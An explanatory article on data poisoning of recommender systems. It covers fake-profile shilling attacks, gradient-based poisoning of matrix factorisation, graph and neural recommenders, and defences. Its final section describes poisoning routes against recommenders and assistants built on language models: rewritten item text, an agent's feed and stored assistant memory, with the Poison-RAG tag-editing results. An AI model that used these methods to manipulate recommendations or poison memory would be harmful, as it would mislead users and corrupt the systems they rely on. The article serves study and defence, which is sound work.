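# Data Poisoning of Recommender and Personalisation Systems, and Defences Using Verified Cohorts and Differential Privacy

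## How recommenders learn from users and how false data changes them

A recommender system selects which items an online service shows to each user, such as the products on a shop's home page, the next film on a streaming service, or the posts in a feed. Many of these systems rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of other people. The method needs data from many users but no knowledge of the items, and on most services anyone who can open an account can add to that data. An attacker can exploit this access through data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by recommending a certain book to people who would otherwise never have seen it. Older papers call the practice "shilling" or "profile injection".

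Concern about dishonest raters is about as old as automated collaborative filtering. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that predicted which articles readers would enjoy on Usenet, an early worldwide network of discussion boards. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5 under pseudonyms. The designers expected most ratings to be honest, because a reader who rated dishonestly would get poor predictions. That argument is reasonable for people who want to read the news, but it fails for an attacker, who opens an account only to influence what others see. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues) traced the weakness mostly to the openness of such systems and their dependence on users' judgments.

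### The user-item matrix

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds what the service knows about that user and item, and most cells are empty. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues pointed out in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* that even active customers of a large shop may have bought well under 1% of its catalogue, since 1% of two million books is 20,000 books. The service predicts values for the empty cells, then recommends the items with the highest predicted values.

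The filled cells contain either explicit ratings or implicit signals. Explicit ratings are opinions that users state, such as stars or a thumbs-up. Implicit signals are records of behaviour, such as clicks, views, purchases and searches. With implicit data, the cell usually holds a 1 if the user did something with the item and a 0 or a blank if not. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) notes that a 1 does not show that the user liked the item, and a 0 may only show that the user never came across it. To promote an item, a fake user has to give it a high score on a rating site, but only has to click it on a click-based service.

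### User neighbours, and what two fake users can do to them

The oldest way to fill a cell is to ask what similar people thought. The system compares the target user's row with every other row, keeps the most similar users (the "neighbours") and averages their ratings of the item. In the normalised version that Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, set out, more similar neighbours count for more:

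predicted rating = Σ (similarity × neighbour's rating) / Σ |similarity|

A common measure of similarity between two users is the correlation between their ratings of items both have rated. It runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to +1 (the same pattern of likes and dislikes).

Suppose a service is predicting how a target user would rate item X. Three genuine neighbours have rated it, and an attacker has added two fake users who copy the target's ratings of four films and give X the top score.

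| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Item X | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | |
| Genuine 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Genuine 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Genuine 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |

With a plain average, the three genuine neighbours' ratings of X (2, 2 and 3) give a prediction of 2.33. Including the two fake users raises it to 3.4. Many systems keep only the most similar users. If this one keeps three, it keeps both fakes and the genuine user who gave a 3, and the prediction rises to 4.33. X then looks like a strong recommendation, although the target would probably have disliked it.

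Weighting neighbours by similarity makes the jump larger than under plain averaging, because a fake user who copies somebody's tastes gets the maximum weight. With weighting, the honest prediction is 2.48 and the five-neighbour prediction is 3.79. The four films are called filler items, which a fake user rates only to resemble genuine users. A real attacker would rarely know one person's tastes this exactly and would imitate a type of customer instead.

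### Item neighbours and matrix factorisation

Sarwar and colleagues compared items instead of users. Their method finds items similar to X, meaning items that the same people tend to rate in the same way, and predicts the target user's rating of X from that user's own ratings of those items. They wanted faster predictions, and a shop can compute the similarities in advance because they change slowly. A fake user's 5 for X no longer enters the average directly, because the average contains only the target's ratings. As long as the similarities are positive, the prediction cannot exceed the target's highest rating among the neighbouring items. The attacker instead has to change the similarities, by adding fake users who give high ratings to both X and films that the target loves, until the system treats X as similar to those films.

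Matrix factorisation, the third method, replaces direct comparison with a compact model. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the version that became standard after the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. The model gives each user u a short list of numbers, the vector p_u, and each item i a vector q_i of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is their inner product:

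r̂_ui = q_i · p_u

The system predicts a rating by multiplying the user's and the film's lists of numbers, called vectors, entry by entry and adding up the results. An entry might measure how serious the film is in one list and how much the user likes serious films in the other, though many learned entries have no obvious meaning. Training adjusts the vectors to minimise the squared differences between predicted and known ratings, with a penalty on large vectors to keep the model from merely memorising the data.

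False data changes the result of that search. A fake user who copies the target's tastes gets a vector close to the target's. If the fake user then rates item X a 5, training adjusts q_X to bring its inner product with the fake user's vector near 5, which also raises its inner product with the target's vector. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) uses this movement of the item's vector as a warning sign. One common training procedure holds all the user vectors fixed and solves for each item's vector using only that item's ratings. Two fake ratings therefore have a large effect on an item with five ratings in total and almost none on an item with five thousand. This makes new and obscure items easier to push than popular ones, regardless of the platform's size.

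Practical versions add a correction for each item's general popularity. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film scores 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average, so the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. If fake ratings pushed the correction for *Titanic* from 0.5 to 0.8, the estimate would rise by 0.3 for every user, whatever their tastes.

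Newer systems often replace the inner product with a neural network. They still train on users' recorded behaviour, so attackers can still poison them with false data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) found that fake users built to attack one network design also worked against systems with other designs.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. Poisoning results mean little without one, because almost any system fails against an attacker with unlimited accounts.

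An attacker may aim to raise a chosen item (promotion), lower one (demotion) or make recommendations worse overall (an untargeted attack). Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, associate promotion and demotion with individual sellers, and untargeted attacks with rivals of the platform. Most experiments study promotion. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) justifies this focus by arguing that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others until it drops off the list. That argument works for short lists of recommendations, but less well where users see the predicted score itself.

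Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. In the white-box setting the attacker has full access to the model, which is rarely realistic; *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses this setting to find the upper bound of the possible damage. Papers define "black-box" differently. In the 2023 paper, a black-box attacker does not know the model but has the interaction data. In *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only part of the data, uses it to train a substitute model, and tests fake users on the substitute. Papers also disagree about whether attackers can get the data. The 2021 paper on deep learning points out that ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, while *Spattack* (2025) calls access to complete interaction histories unrealistic in many deployments. Both can be right, because shops publish reviews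 but keep click logs private. An attack that needs the full interaction matrix is therefore more plausible against a system that learns from reviews than against one that learns from clicks.

An attacker's budget is the number of fake accounts and the number of ratings or clicks each may contribute. Papers usually give the number of accounts as a share of all users. Mao and colleagues take 1% as the level that earlier attacks typically needed and report effects at 0.05%. On a platform with a million users, those shares are 10,000 and 500 accounts. On MovieLens 1M, a widely used public set of film ratings from about 6,000 people, 0.05% is three accounts. Percentages from small datasets can make an attack sound harder or easier than it would be elsewhere, so the absolute number is worth working out each time.

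Poisoning training data also differs from hijacking a real user's history. In poisoning, the attacker adds rows to the matrix, which changes the model for many people. In hijacking, the attacker takes over someone's account, or makes their browser send clicks, and so writes false entries into one genuine row. This distorts the victim's recommendations even if the model doesn't change, because their history is an input to every prediction made for them. Hijacking can become poisoning when the operator next retrains the model, because the hijacked rows are then part of the training data. These rows come from accounts with real owners, real purchases and years of ordinary use.

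Wang and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. Model poisoning arises mainly in federated systems, where users' devices do part of the training and a malicious device can upload false model updates instead of false ratings.

### Measuring the damage

Studies of promotion and demotion often use two measures. One is prediction shift, the change an attack causes in an item's predicted rating, usually averaged over users. In the worked example, with plain averages, the shift for the target user is 1.07 when all five neighbours count and 2.00 when only three do.

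Hit ratio is the share of genuine users who see the target item in their top-N list, the N items that the service ranks highest for them. Researchers write it HR@N, so HR@20 refers to lists of twenty. Prediction shift and hit ratio can give different results. If the last item on a user's top-ten list has a predicted rating of 4.2, raising X from 2.33 to 3.4 is a large prediction shift but leaves X off the list, while raising it to 4.33 puts X on the list. An item already at 4.15 would need an increase of just over 0.05. Since most services now show ranked lists instead of predicted ratings, hit ratio is closer to what an attacker gains.

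A hit ratio still has to be compared with a baseline. In one test by Mao and colleagues, on Amazon book data with 0.05% fake users, HR@20 was 0.38%, or about four in every thousand genuine users. The figure is small, but the closest comparable attack scored zero. Neither measure suits untargeted attacks, so researchers report the loss of accuracy across all recommendations instead.

### Where four defences act

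The total damage depends on how many fake users get in, how many of them stay, how much each can change and how long the effect lasts. Four defences correspond to these quantities:

- Verified cohorts limit how many fake users enter the trusted data, by making each account pass a check first.
- Anomaly detection limits how many stay, by finding accounts whose behaviour looks wrong (two identical rows, as in the table above, would be an easy catch) and removing them before training.
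- Differential privacy limits how much each one can change, by adding random noise so that no single user's data has much effect on the result.
- Provenance logs limit how long the damage lasts, by recording where each training event came from and which models used it, so that the operator can take bad data out again.

"Verified cohort" has no standard definition. Here it means a set of accounts that passed a stated check, such as a purchase, proof of identity, a minimum time on the service or recruitment by the operator, and whose data the system treats as more reliable. The system can still learn from other accounts but give their data less weight. Koren and colleagues described a method that could be used for this, which gives each rating a confidence weight during training. One reason they gave for it was that adversarial users may try to tilt the ratings.

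### Simulation, proof and field observation

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from simulations, in which researchers add fake users to a public dataset and compare recommenders trained with and without them. Because researchers control the whole experiment, they can measure exactly how much damage the fake users caused and how much of it a defence prevented, but not whether anyone could have registered those accounts on a live service. Mao and colleagues state that an attacker with a small budget still faces the cost of registration, bot detection and other fraud checks, and that they did not test an attack against all of these together. Simulations also tend to stop early. Wang and colleagues observe that research concentrates on immediate effects, although later genuine data may dilute the poison as the system retrains. Success in simulation also shows only that a defence works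 against the attacks researchers tried, which is weak assurance against an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and designs the fake data around it.

Certified robustness is a proved limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The limit holds only for a particular training method and a maximum number of fake users, and an operator cannot learn from the proof whether the real number is below that maximum. Even a correct limit may be too loose to be useful.

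Only observation of live platforms can show whether people carry out such attacks, at what scale and for what price. This is difficult because researchers know only the fake users that somebody has caught, whereas in a simulation they know all of them. They also seldom have an unattacked copy of the service for comparison. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) catalogued more than 30 attacks and more than 40 countermeasures in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, but Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, still find that work on defences rarely deals with real, unlabelled data.

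## Simulated attacks on rating data

In the standard simulation, researchers train a recommender on a public set of ratings, then add fake users, train it again and record the change for a chosen target item. They repeat this with several target items, typically five to fifty, and report the average change.

Many simulated attacks use the MovieLens 100K dataset, which holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, so an attack with 1% fake users means nine or ten accounts. The experiments differ mostly in how they choose the fake users' ratings. Early researchers wrote simple rules for this, while later ones used algorithms to search for the most damaging ratings.

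### Profiles written by hand

Michael O'Mahony and colleagues ran some of the first experiments, on recommenders that predict a user's ratings from those of similar users. Mobasher and colleagues report that O'Mahony's team copied whole rating histories from the database and added a high rating for the target item to each copy. The copies were almost identical to genuine users' histories, and the attacks succeeded in both raising and lowering predicted ratings. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues call this a perfect-knowledge attack and doubt that a real attacker could imitate the data so exactly.

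Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, gave the attacker far less information. They used about a million ratings by 7,463 MovieLens users and chose 22 target films with between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who gave every target film 5 stars to promote it or 1 star to demote it. In the random attack, the fake users rated all the non-target films at random around the overall mean of 3.6. In the average attack, they rated each of these films around its own mean, which MovieLens displayed. The fake users had to rate every film because the recommender discounted the similarity between users who had rated few of the same films.

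Lam and Riedl examined whether the choice of algorithm matters, whether attacks affect recommendation lists in the same way as predicted ratings, whether an operator would notice an attack, and which items are easiest to push. For the lists, they counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40, since half of all MovieLens recommendation searches ended within the first 40 films. The table gives the results with 100 fake users and converts the paper's percentage increases into numbers of films.

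| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift (stars) | Target films in the average top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User neighbours | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 before, about 10 after |
| User neighbours | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 before, about 11.5 after |
| Item neighbours | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 before, about 0.8 after |
| Item neighbours | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 before, about 0.5 after |

Against the user-neighbour method, 100 fake accounts were enough to fill more than a quarter of everyone's recommendation list with the target films. The item-neighbour method was much more resistant. A reviewer suggested that the user-neighbour method was weak only because it consulted just 20 neighbours, which fake users could easily crowd out. Lam and Riedl repeated some tests with 500 neighbours and found that the results changed very little, and that the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

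A larger shift in predicted ratings did not always put more target films on the recommendation lists. Against item neighbours, the random attack hardly moved the predictions but more than tripled the number of target films on the lists, while the average attack moved predictions almost seven times as far and only doubled the number. Random fake users who gave the target films 1 star, in an attempt to demote them, made them appear more than four times as often. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this.

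The recommender's average error never rose by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. Accounts that had rated 3,404 films each would have been easy to spot, however. Under the user-neighbour method, films with few ratings gained the most places on the lists. How much genuine users disagreed about a film made no difference to the number of places it gained.

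Burke and colleagues explain why the item-neighbour method resisted the average attack. The method treats two films as similar if the same people rate both above, or both below, their personal average. In this attack, the fake users give all the filler films ordinary ratings and the target a 5. This changes the target's similarity to every filler film by about the same amount, so the target does not come to resemble any film in particular. To make the target resemble chosen films, fake users have to rate those films high and the others low.

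Mobasher and colleagues based an attack on this idea. They began with the favourite-item attack, in which the attacker knows what one user loves and creates fake users who love the same things and the target. Nobody is likely to have that knowledge, and each victim requires separate fake users. The segment attack targets a market niche instead of an individual. In the main test the niche was horror fans, defined as users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The fake users gave the highest rating to such films and to the target, and the lowest to their other filler items. An attacker can assemble a similar list from any website that ranks horror films.

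Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues measured the result on MovieLens 100K in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. Against a recommender that used item neighbours, ten fake users raised the target's predicted rating among horror fans by about 0.6 stars, which would lift an average film from 3.6 to 4.2. The effect averaged over all users was unremarkable. That would not matter to an attacker who wanted to reach only horror fans, but a researcher who reported only the overall average would have understated the damage. Mobasher and colleagues also defined the niche more loosely and found a strong effect even on people who shared a liking for only two of the films.

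The bandwagon attack requires the least research from the attacker. The fake users give the highest rating to current best-sellers, which many genuine users have rated, and random ratings to some other items. Mobasher and colleagues found that it was nearly as effective as the average attack, even though the attacker doesn't need to know the mean rating of every item.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Effect with user neighbours | Effect with item neighbours |
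|---|---|---|---|
| Copied profiles | Complete rating histories | Strong | Outside O'Mahony's tests |
| Random | The overall mean rating | Moderate | Weak on predictions |
| Average | The mean rating of each filler item | Strong | Weak |
| Bandwagon | Which items are best-sellers | Nearly as strong as average | Weak |
| Favourite item | One user's favourites | Strong for that user | Strong for that user |
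| Segment | What a group of customers likes | Strong within the group | Moderate within the group |

Williams and colleagues also attacked a recommender that sorts users into overlapping clusters and bases its predictions on the clusters' combined tastes. The segment attack affected this recommender less than it affected one based on item neighbours, especially when there were few fake users. Beyond 5%, adding more fake users made little difference. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter as much as the choice of attack, at least when the attack isn't tailored to the algorithm.

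### Fake ratings as an optimisation problem

Hand-written rules take no account of how the recommender under attack learns. An attacker who knows its training method can treat the choice of fake ratings as a problem with two levels. Call the genuine ratings R, the fake ratings F, the model's parameters θ, the training error L and the attacker's gain G:

choose F to maximise G(θ*(F)), where θ*(F) is the θ that minimises L(θ; R and F together)

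At the lower level, the operator trains the model θ* as usual on whatever data are present. At the upper level, the attacker searches for the fake data F that make the trained model most useful to the attacker. The budget limits the number of fake users in F and the number of ratings each can have.

An exact solution is infeasible to compute. On MovieLens 100K there are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to pick ten filler films for a single fake user, and testing each one requires retraining the model. Ratings are also whole stars and hit ratios change in steps, so a small change in F usually has no effect on the hit ratio and doesn't show how to improve the attack. Researchers therefore let the fake ratings take any value between the lowest and the highest, replace the hit ratio with a smooth function, follow its gradient, and round the ratings to whole stars at the end.

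Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found a way to calculate the slope for matrix factorisation. When training has finished, each item's vector strikes an exact balance between the pull of its ratings and the penalty on large vectors. If a fake rating changes slightly, the vector has to move to restore the balance, and the size of this movement follows without further training:

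change in q_j per extra star from fake user f = (λI + Σ p_u p_uᵀ)⁻¹ p_f

Here q_j is the vector of item j, p_f is the fake user's vector, λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and the sum covers everyone who rated item j. Suppose λ is 1 and every user's vector is the single number 1. One extra star from a fake user then moves the prediction by 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1 stars, for an item with nine ratings, and by 0.001 stars for an item with 999. The formula is approximate because it holds the genuine users' vectors fixed, but it quantifies how vulnerable items with few ratings are.

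Their algorithm trains the model, calculates the slope, adjusts the fake ratings and repeats until the ratings settle. Li and colleagues tested it on 20 million MovieLens ratings by 138,000 people. They assumed an attacker who knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, partly to study the worst case and partly because insiders can leak this information. One version picked the filler films at random and optimised only the ratings. It did the most damage to accuracy, but a simple statistical test could distinguish its choice of films from that of genuine users. A second version pulled the fake ratings towards each film's usual mean and spread. It did slightly less damage, and the same test no longer found a clear difference. Both versions did more damage than random ratings.

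The gain G can represent different aims. Li and colleagues used the predicted ratings of chosen items, the total disturbance of all predictions, and mixtures of the two. Giving the disturbance a negative weight lets an attacker promote an item while leaving other recommendations unchanged, which makes the attack harder to notice. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attack that promotes an item to one group, such as women, and limits the effect on everyone else. The paper measures the attack's success by the difference between the two groups' hit ratios. Such an attack can make a service treat groups unequally even when its overall hit ratio barely changes.

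#### Graphs

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a kind of recommender that eBay and Huawei's app store have used. It treats users and items as points in a network, and each rating as a link between a user and an item. To recommend items to someone, the system simulates a random walk that starts from that person and follows strong links more often than weak ones, with a fixed chance at each step of jumping back to the start. It then recommends the items the person hasn't rated that the walk visits most often. A fake user who rates both a well-connected film and the item the attacker wants to promote creates a path between them.

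To get a smooth substitute for the hit ratio, Fang and colleagues compared the target t with each item i on a genuine user's recommendation list:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_t)/b))

The scores s_i and s_t are the shares of time the walk spends at item i and at the target, and b is a small constant. The value of g is near 1 if item i is well ahead of the target and near 0 if the target is well ahead. The sum over all listed items and all users falls as the target climbs, and an algorithm can reduce it by following its slope. Fang and colleagues added the fake users one at a time and used the result only to choose which items each should rate. They drew the ratings from around each item's mean, as in the average attack.

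#### Influence functions

Two years later, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, applied the same substitute to matrix factorisation and asked which genuine users the attacker should aim at. They answered with influence functions, which estimate how removing one data point would change a model's prediction, without retraining the model:

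effect on prediction ≈ (1/N) · (∇r̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

N is the number of ratings. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how strongly the rating in question pulls on the model's parameters. H is the curvature of the training error, and its inverse determines how far the parameters move in response. The gradient ∇r̂ measures how much the prediction depends on the parameters. Fang and colleagues added up these effects for each user's ratings, selected the 400 users with the greatest total influence on predictions for the target item, and optimised the fake ratings for those 400 alone.

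On a set of Yelp reviews by 11,534 users, 58 fake accounts (0.5%) aimed at users chosen with influence functions raised the target's hit ratio in top-ten lists from 0.15% to 22.6%. Choosing users this way contributed only modestly to the result. Aiming at 400 randomly chosen users gave a hit ratio of 16.5%, and aiming at all users gave 23.0%. In the nine other comparisons with the attack on all users, choosing users by influence gave a higher hit ratio, usually by about one percentage point.

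#### Neural models

Retraining a neural network after every small adjustment would take too long, so *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* describes a shortcut. The target model runs matrix factorisation and a small neural network side by side and merges their results. The researchers trained a substitute model, altered it to simulate a recommender that an attacker had already compromised, and used its predictions to choose each fake user's filler items. After creating each fake user, they could lower the chance of picking the same items again, which kept the accounts from looking alike and, on the smaller film dataset, made the attack stronger. Because neural network training varies between runs, they trained the target model 30 times and averaged the results.

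The next table compares the three attacks, each with 1% fake users. All figures are hit ratios for top-ten lists, with randomly chosen target items. The last column gives the best result from an older attack in the same test.

| Model attacked | Dataset | Genuine users | Fake users | Before | New attack | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | MovieLens 100K | 943 | 9 | 0.22% | 0.69% | 0.30% |
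| Graph | Amazon Instant Video | 5,073 | 51 | 0.19% | 6.25% | 3.97% |
| Matrix factorisation | Amazon Digital Music | 8,844 | 88 | 0.17% | 25.67% | 19.85% |
| Matrix factorisation | Yelp | 11,534 | 115 | 0.15% | 44.15% | 41.62% |
| Neural | MovieLens 100K | 943 | 9 | 0.25% | 0.46% | 0.35% |

The dataset accounts for much of the variation. An average film in MovieLens 100K has about 59 ratings, so adding nine changes little. An average item in the Amazon video set has between four and five, so 51 fake users who all give the target the highest rating make it one of the more heavily rated items in the catalogue. On the larger MovieLens 1M, the neural attack needed 5% fake users, around 300 accounts, to raise the hit ratio from 0.17% to 0.99%. A bandwagon attack of the same size reached 0.80%.

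Optimising fake profiles helps most when the attacker has few accounts. With 1% fake users on the Amazon video data, the graph attack achieved more than 1.5 times the hit ratio of random profiles. With 5%, the hit ratios were 29.7% for the graph attack and 26.9% for random profiles, so an attacker who can create many accounts cheaply has little reason to optimise the profiles.

An experiment with the neural model supports this. Normally every fake user gives the target item the top rating. When the researchers dropped this rule and let each attack choose all its items, simple attacks had no effect, and their own attack, with 5% fake users on MovieLens 100K, reached a hit ratio of 0.64% instead of 1.51%. Most of the damage therefore comes from having many accounts give the target the top rating. The choice of filler items adds to the damage, but in several tests the hit ratio fell as the fake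 users rated more items. The researchers could only guess why.

Multiples can also exaggerate an attack's effect when the starting value is tiny. Fang and colleagues report that their graph attack made unpopular videos appear in about 580 times as many lists. This multiple is large mostly because the hit ratio started at only 0.01%, though its rise to 5.76% is still a serious effect.

### Attacks built for the wrong model

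An attacker who cannot see the model has to optimise the fake ratings against a substitute, and those ratings may not work on the real one. Fang and colleagues tested this in 2018 by feeding fake users designed for the graph recommender to one that used matrix factorisation. On the film data, with 1% fake users, the hit ratio rose from 1.04% to 1.24%, compared with 1.25% for random profiles. On the video data, it rose from 0.01% to 41.6%, compared with 41.4% for random profiles. The optimised fake users still raised the hit ratio, but only by about as much as random profiles did.

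This is expected because the optimisation searches for whatever raises the target in one trained model, including accidents of that model's structure. For example, a filler item may be valuable because it lies on many random walks, which matrix factorisation does not use. High ratings for the target, by contrast, carry over to almost any collaborative filter, because all of them learn from ratings.

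In 2020, Fang, Gong and Liu compared their attack on matrix factorisation with the two attacks by Li and colleagues, but not with random profiles. One of those older attacks chose its filler items at random and still reached 41.6% on Yelp, against 44.2% for the new one. On data this sparse, matrix factorisation may be so easy to mislead that a better attack gains little.

Xie and colleagues describe the failure to transfer as overfitting to the substitute model. They tested RevAdv, an established attack that uses the gradients of a substitute matrix factorisation model, on MovieLens 1M. It raised the top-ten hit ratio by 32% on the substitute but by only 16% to 22% on three other models.

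The proposed remedy, Sharpness-Aware Poisoning, adds a third level between the attacker's search and the model's training. In each round, the algorithm trains the substitute model on the genuine and fake data. It then looks for the small shift in the substitute's parameters, within a set distance, that weakens the attack most. Finally, it improves the fake data against this shifted model instead of the original. Fake data that still work after the worst nearby shift should depend less on the details of one particular model. Finding the shift takes one extra gradient calculation per round, which adds little computation.

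Xie and colleagues added the procedure to five existing attacks and tried them on five models. The attacker knew all the genuine data but not the model, and controlled 1% fake users, or 60 accounts on MovieLens 1M. Each fake user had as many interactions as the average genuine user. A hit meant that at least one of five target items appeared in a user's top 20. These are the hit ratios for RevAdv, averaged over ten runs:

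| Model under attack | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, matrix factorisation for clicks (the substitute) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR, trained to rank pairs of items | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN, a graph neural network | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL, a graph network with an added self-supervised task | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL, a simpler relative of SGL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

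The gain on BPR and LightGCN is much larger than the variation between runs. The attack's effect on BPR grew from 0.39 to 1.40 percentage points, a large relative increase. In absolute terms, 60 fake accounts reached about 84 additional people out of 6,014, up from about 23. Results on Gowalla, a set of check-ins at real places by 13,149 users, show the same pattern at lower levels. The hit ratio on LightGCN there rose from 0.99% without an attack to 1.65% with RevAdv and 2.13% with the new procedure.

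The paper also proves that the procedure limits how much less effective an attack can become when it moves to another model, assuming that the other model's parameters are close to the substitute's. This assumption is doubtful because, in matrix factorisation, rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so two models that make identical recommendations may have very different parameters. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof, but they cover only models that represent users and items as vectors and don't test the fake data against neighbour methods.

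Federated recommenders remove some of this guesswork for an attacker. In a typical design, users' ratings and user vectors stay on their own devices. The server sends every device the current item vectors, each device calculates how its user's ratings would change them, and the server combines these updates. A malicious device therefore sees much of the real model in every round and needs no substitute for that part. It can also upload an update that no set of ratings could produce. Few devices hold data about an obscure item, so a handful of malicious ones may supply most of its updates. The attacker can then adjust these updates each round as the shared model changes. However, the attacker usually sees no other user's history and has to keep taking part, since honest updates in later rounds can undo the attack's effect on the item. The server can limit the size of each update, but that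 does not stop many small ones that push in the same direction.

### What the simulations leave out

The datasets are small and mostly old. The GroupLens research group collected the MovieLens 100K set in 1997 and 1998, and researchers were still testing attacks on it in 2021. How the data were filtered matters more than their age. Li and colleagues kept only people who had rated at least 20 films, and Xie and colleagues removed users and places with fewer than 15 interactions from Gowalla. Filtering makes training more stable, but it removes the new and obscure items that a seller would most want to push and that, according to the mathematical analysis, are the easiest to move. Tests on heavily filtered data may therefore understate the danger to new items, while tests on very sparse data, such as the Amazon videos, may overstate the danger to established ones. Xie and colleagues also had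 no real clicks for MovieLens, so they treated each 5-star rating as a positive signal and discarded the other ratings.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything, and most later work still assumes access to the complete ratings. In tests with partial knowledge, attacks appear to do nearly as well. With an accurate sample of only 30% of the MovieLens 1M ratings on which the recommender trained, the neural attack reached a hit ratio of 0.92%, compared with 0.99% with all of them. An outsider's copy of a site's public reviews, however, may be months old, and it leaves out the private click logs. The bandwagon and segment attacks are more plausible in this respect because they require only a list of best-sellers or of popular horror films.

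The basic experiment also omits moderators and registration checks. Mobasher and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that a site could limit how fast users build their profiles, which would favour attacks with few, short profiles over many long ones. Some researchers add a filter to their simulations. When Fang and colleagues did so in 2018, the hit ratios fell but the attack still worked. A filter that uses only ratings is a poor substitute for a platform's staff, who can also check payment details, devices and when accounts appeared.

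Finally, the simulation stops before genuine users can react to the target item. Their later ratings might dilute the effect of the fake ones, but they might also reinforce it. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Dan Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their own ratings towards the prediction on the screen, even when the researchers had manipulated it. If that happens with a promoted item, genuine users add their own inflated ratings, and the item could keep its place after the operator has deleted every fake account. On a service that learns from clicks, users who click on an unfamiliar recommendation out of curiosity would have a similar effect. A hit ratio measured straight after retraining could therefore overestimate or underestimate the lasting damage, and researchers cannot tell which from the standard experiment.

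## Experiments on recommenders and assistants built on language models

The attackers in the rating experiments needed fake users because those recommenders learned only from what users did. Recommenders built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also use written material. This may include item descriptions, a user's history written out as text and notes from earlier conversations, and an attacker can try to plant misleading material in any of them. *GuardAgent* (2026), which proposes a detector for manipulated item text, describes fake profiles as less effective against such systems. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Get the Agents Drunk* that many of these systems rely on information in the prompt or adjust the model with very little data, which leaves little training for fake users to corrupt.

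| Route | What the attacker changes | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item text | Titles, descriptions, tags | The seller or creator, and on some sites users who add tags | Until someone corrects the text and the service processes it again |
| Generated item codes | The histories on which the model trains | Anyone who can open accounts | Until the operator retrains without the fake histories |
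| An AI agent's feed | Posts, and through them the agent's likes | Anyone who can post | As long as the agent keeps liking similar posts |
| Assistant memory | Stored notes | The user, and the author of anything the assistant reads | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note |

### Rewritten item text

A retrieval-augmented recommender uses an embedding model to convert each item's text and a profile of the user into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system retrieves the items whose lists are closest to the user's. A language model then ranks these items. A seller who rewrites a description changes the item's numbers as soon as the service processes the new text, even if nobody retrains a model.

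In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) tested a data poisoning attack on a small MovieLens set with 365 users and 3,079 films. The attacker could edit only the films' tags, short labels such as "zombie" or "survival", and aimed to demote popular films and promote rarely seen ones. The researchers calculated a hit ratio for each group, counting only recommendations that matched the users' own records. At the retrieval step, changing one tag per film, chosen to suit that film, lowered the hit ratio for popular films from 32.3% to 30.2%, and changing five lowered it to 28.1%. The ratio for rarely seen films also fell, from 9.1% to 4.5%, but every value for this group is a multiple of 1/66, so the fall may amount to three hits. Choosing the new tags from one pool for the whole catalogue instead raised the ratio for popular films to between 40.1% and 43.8%.

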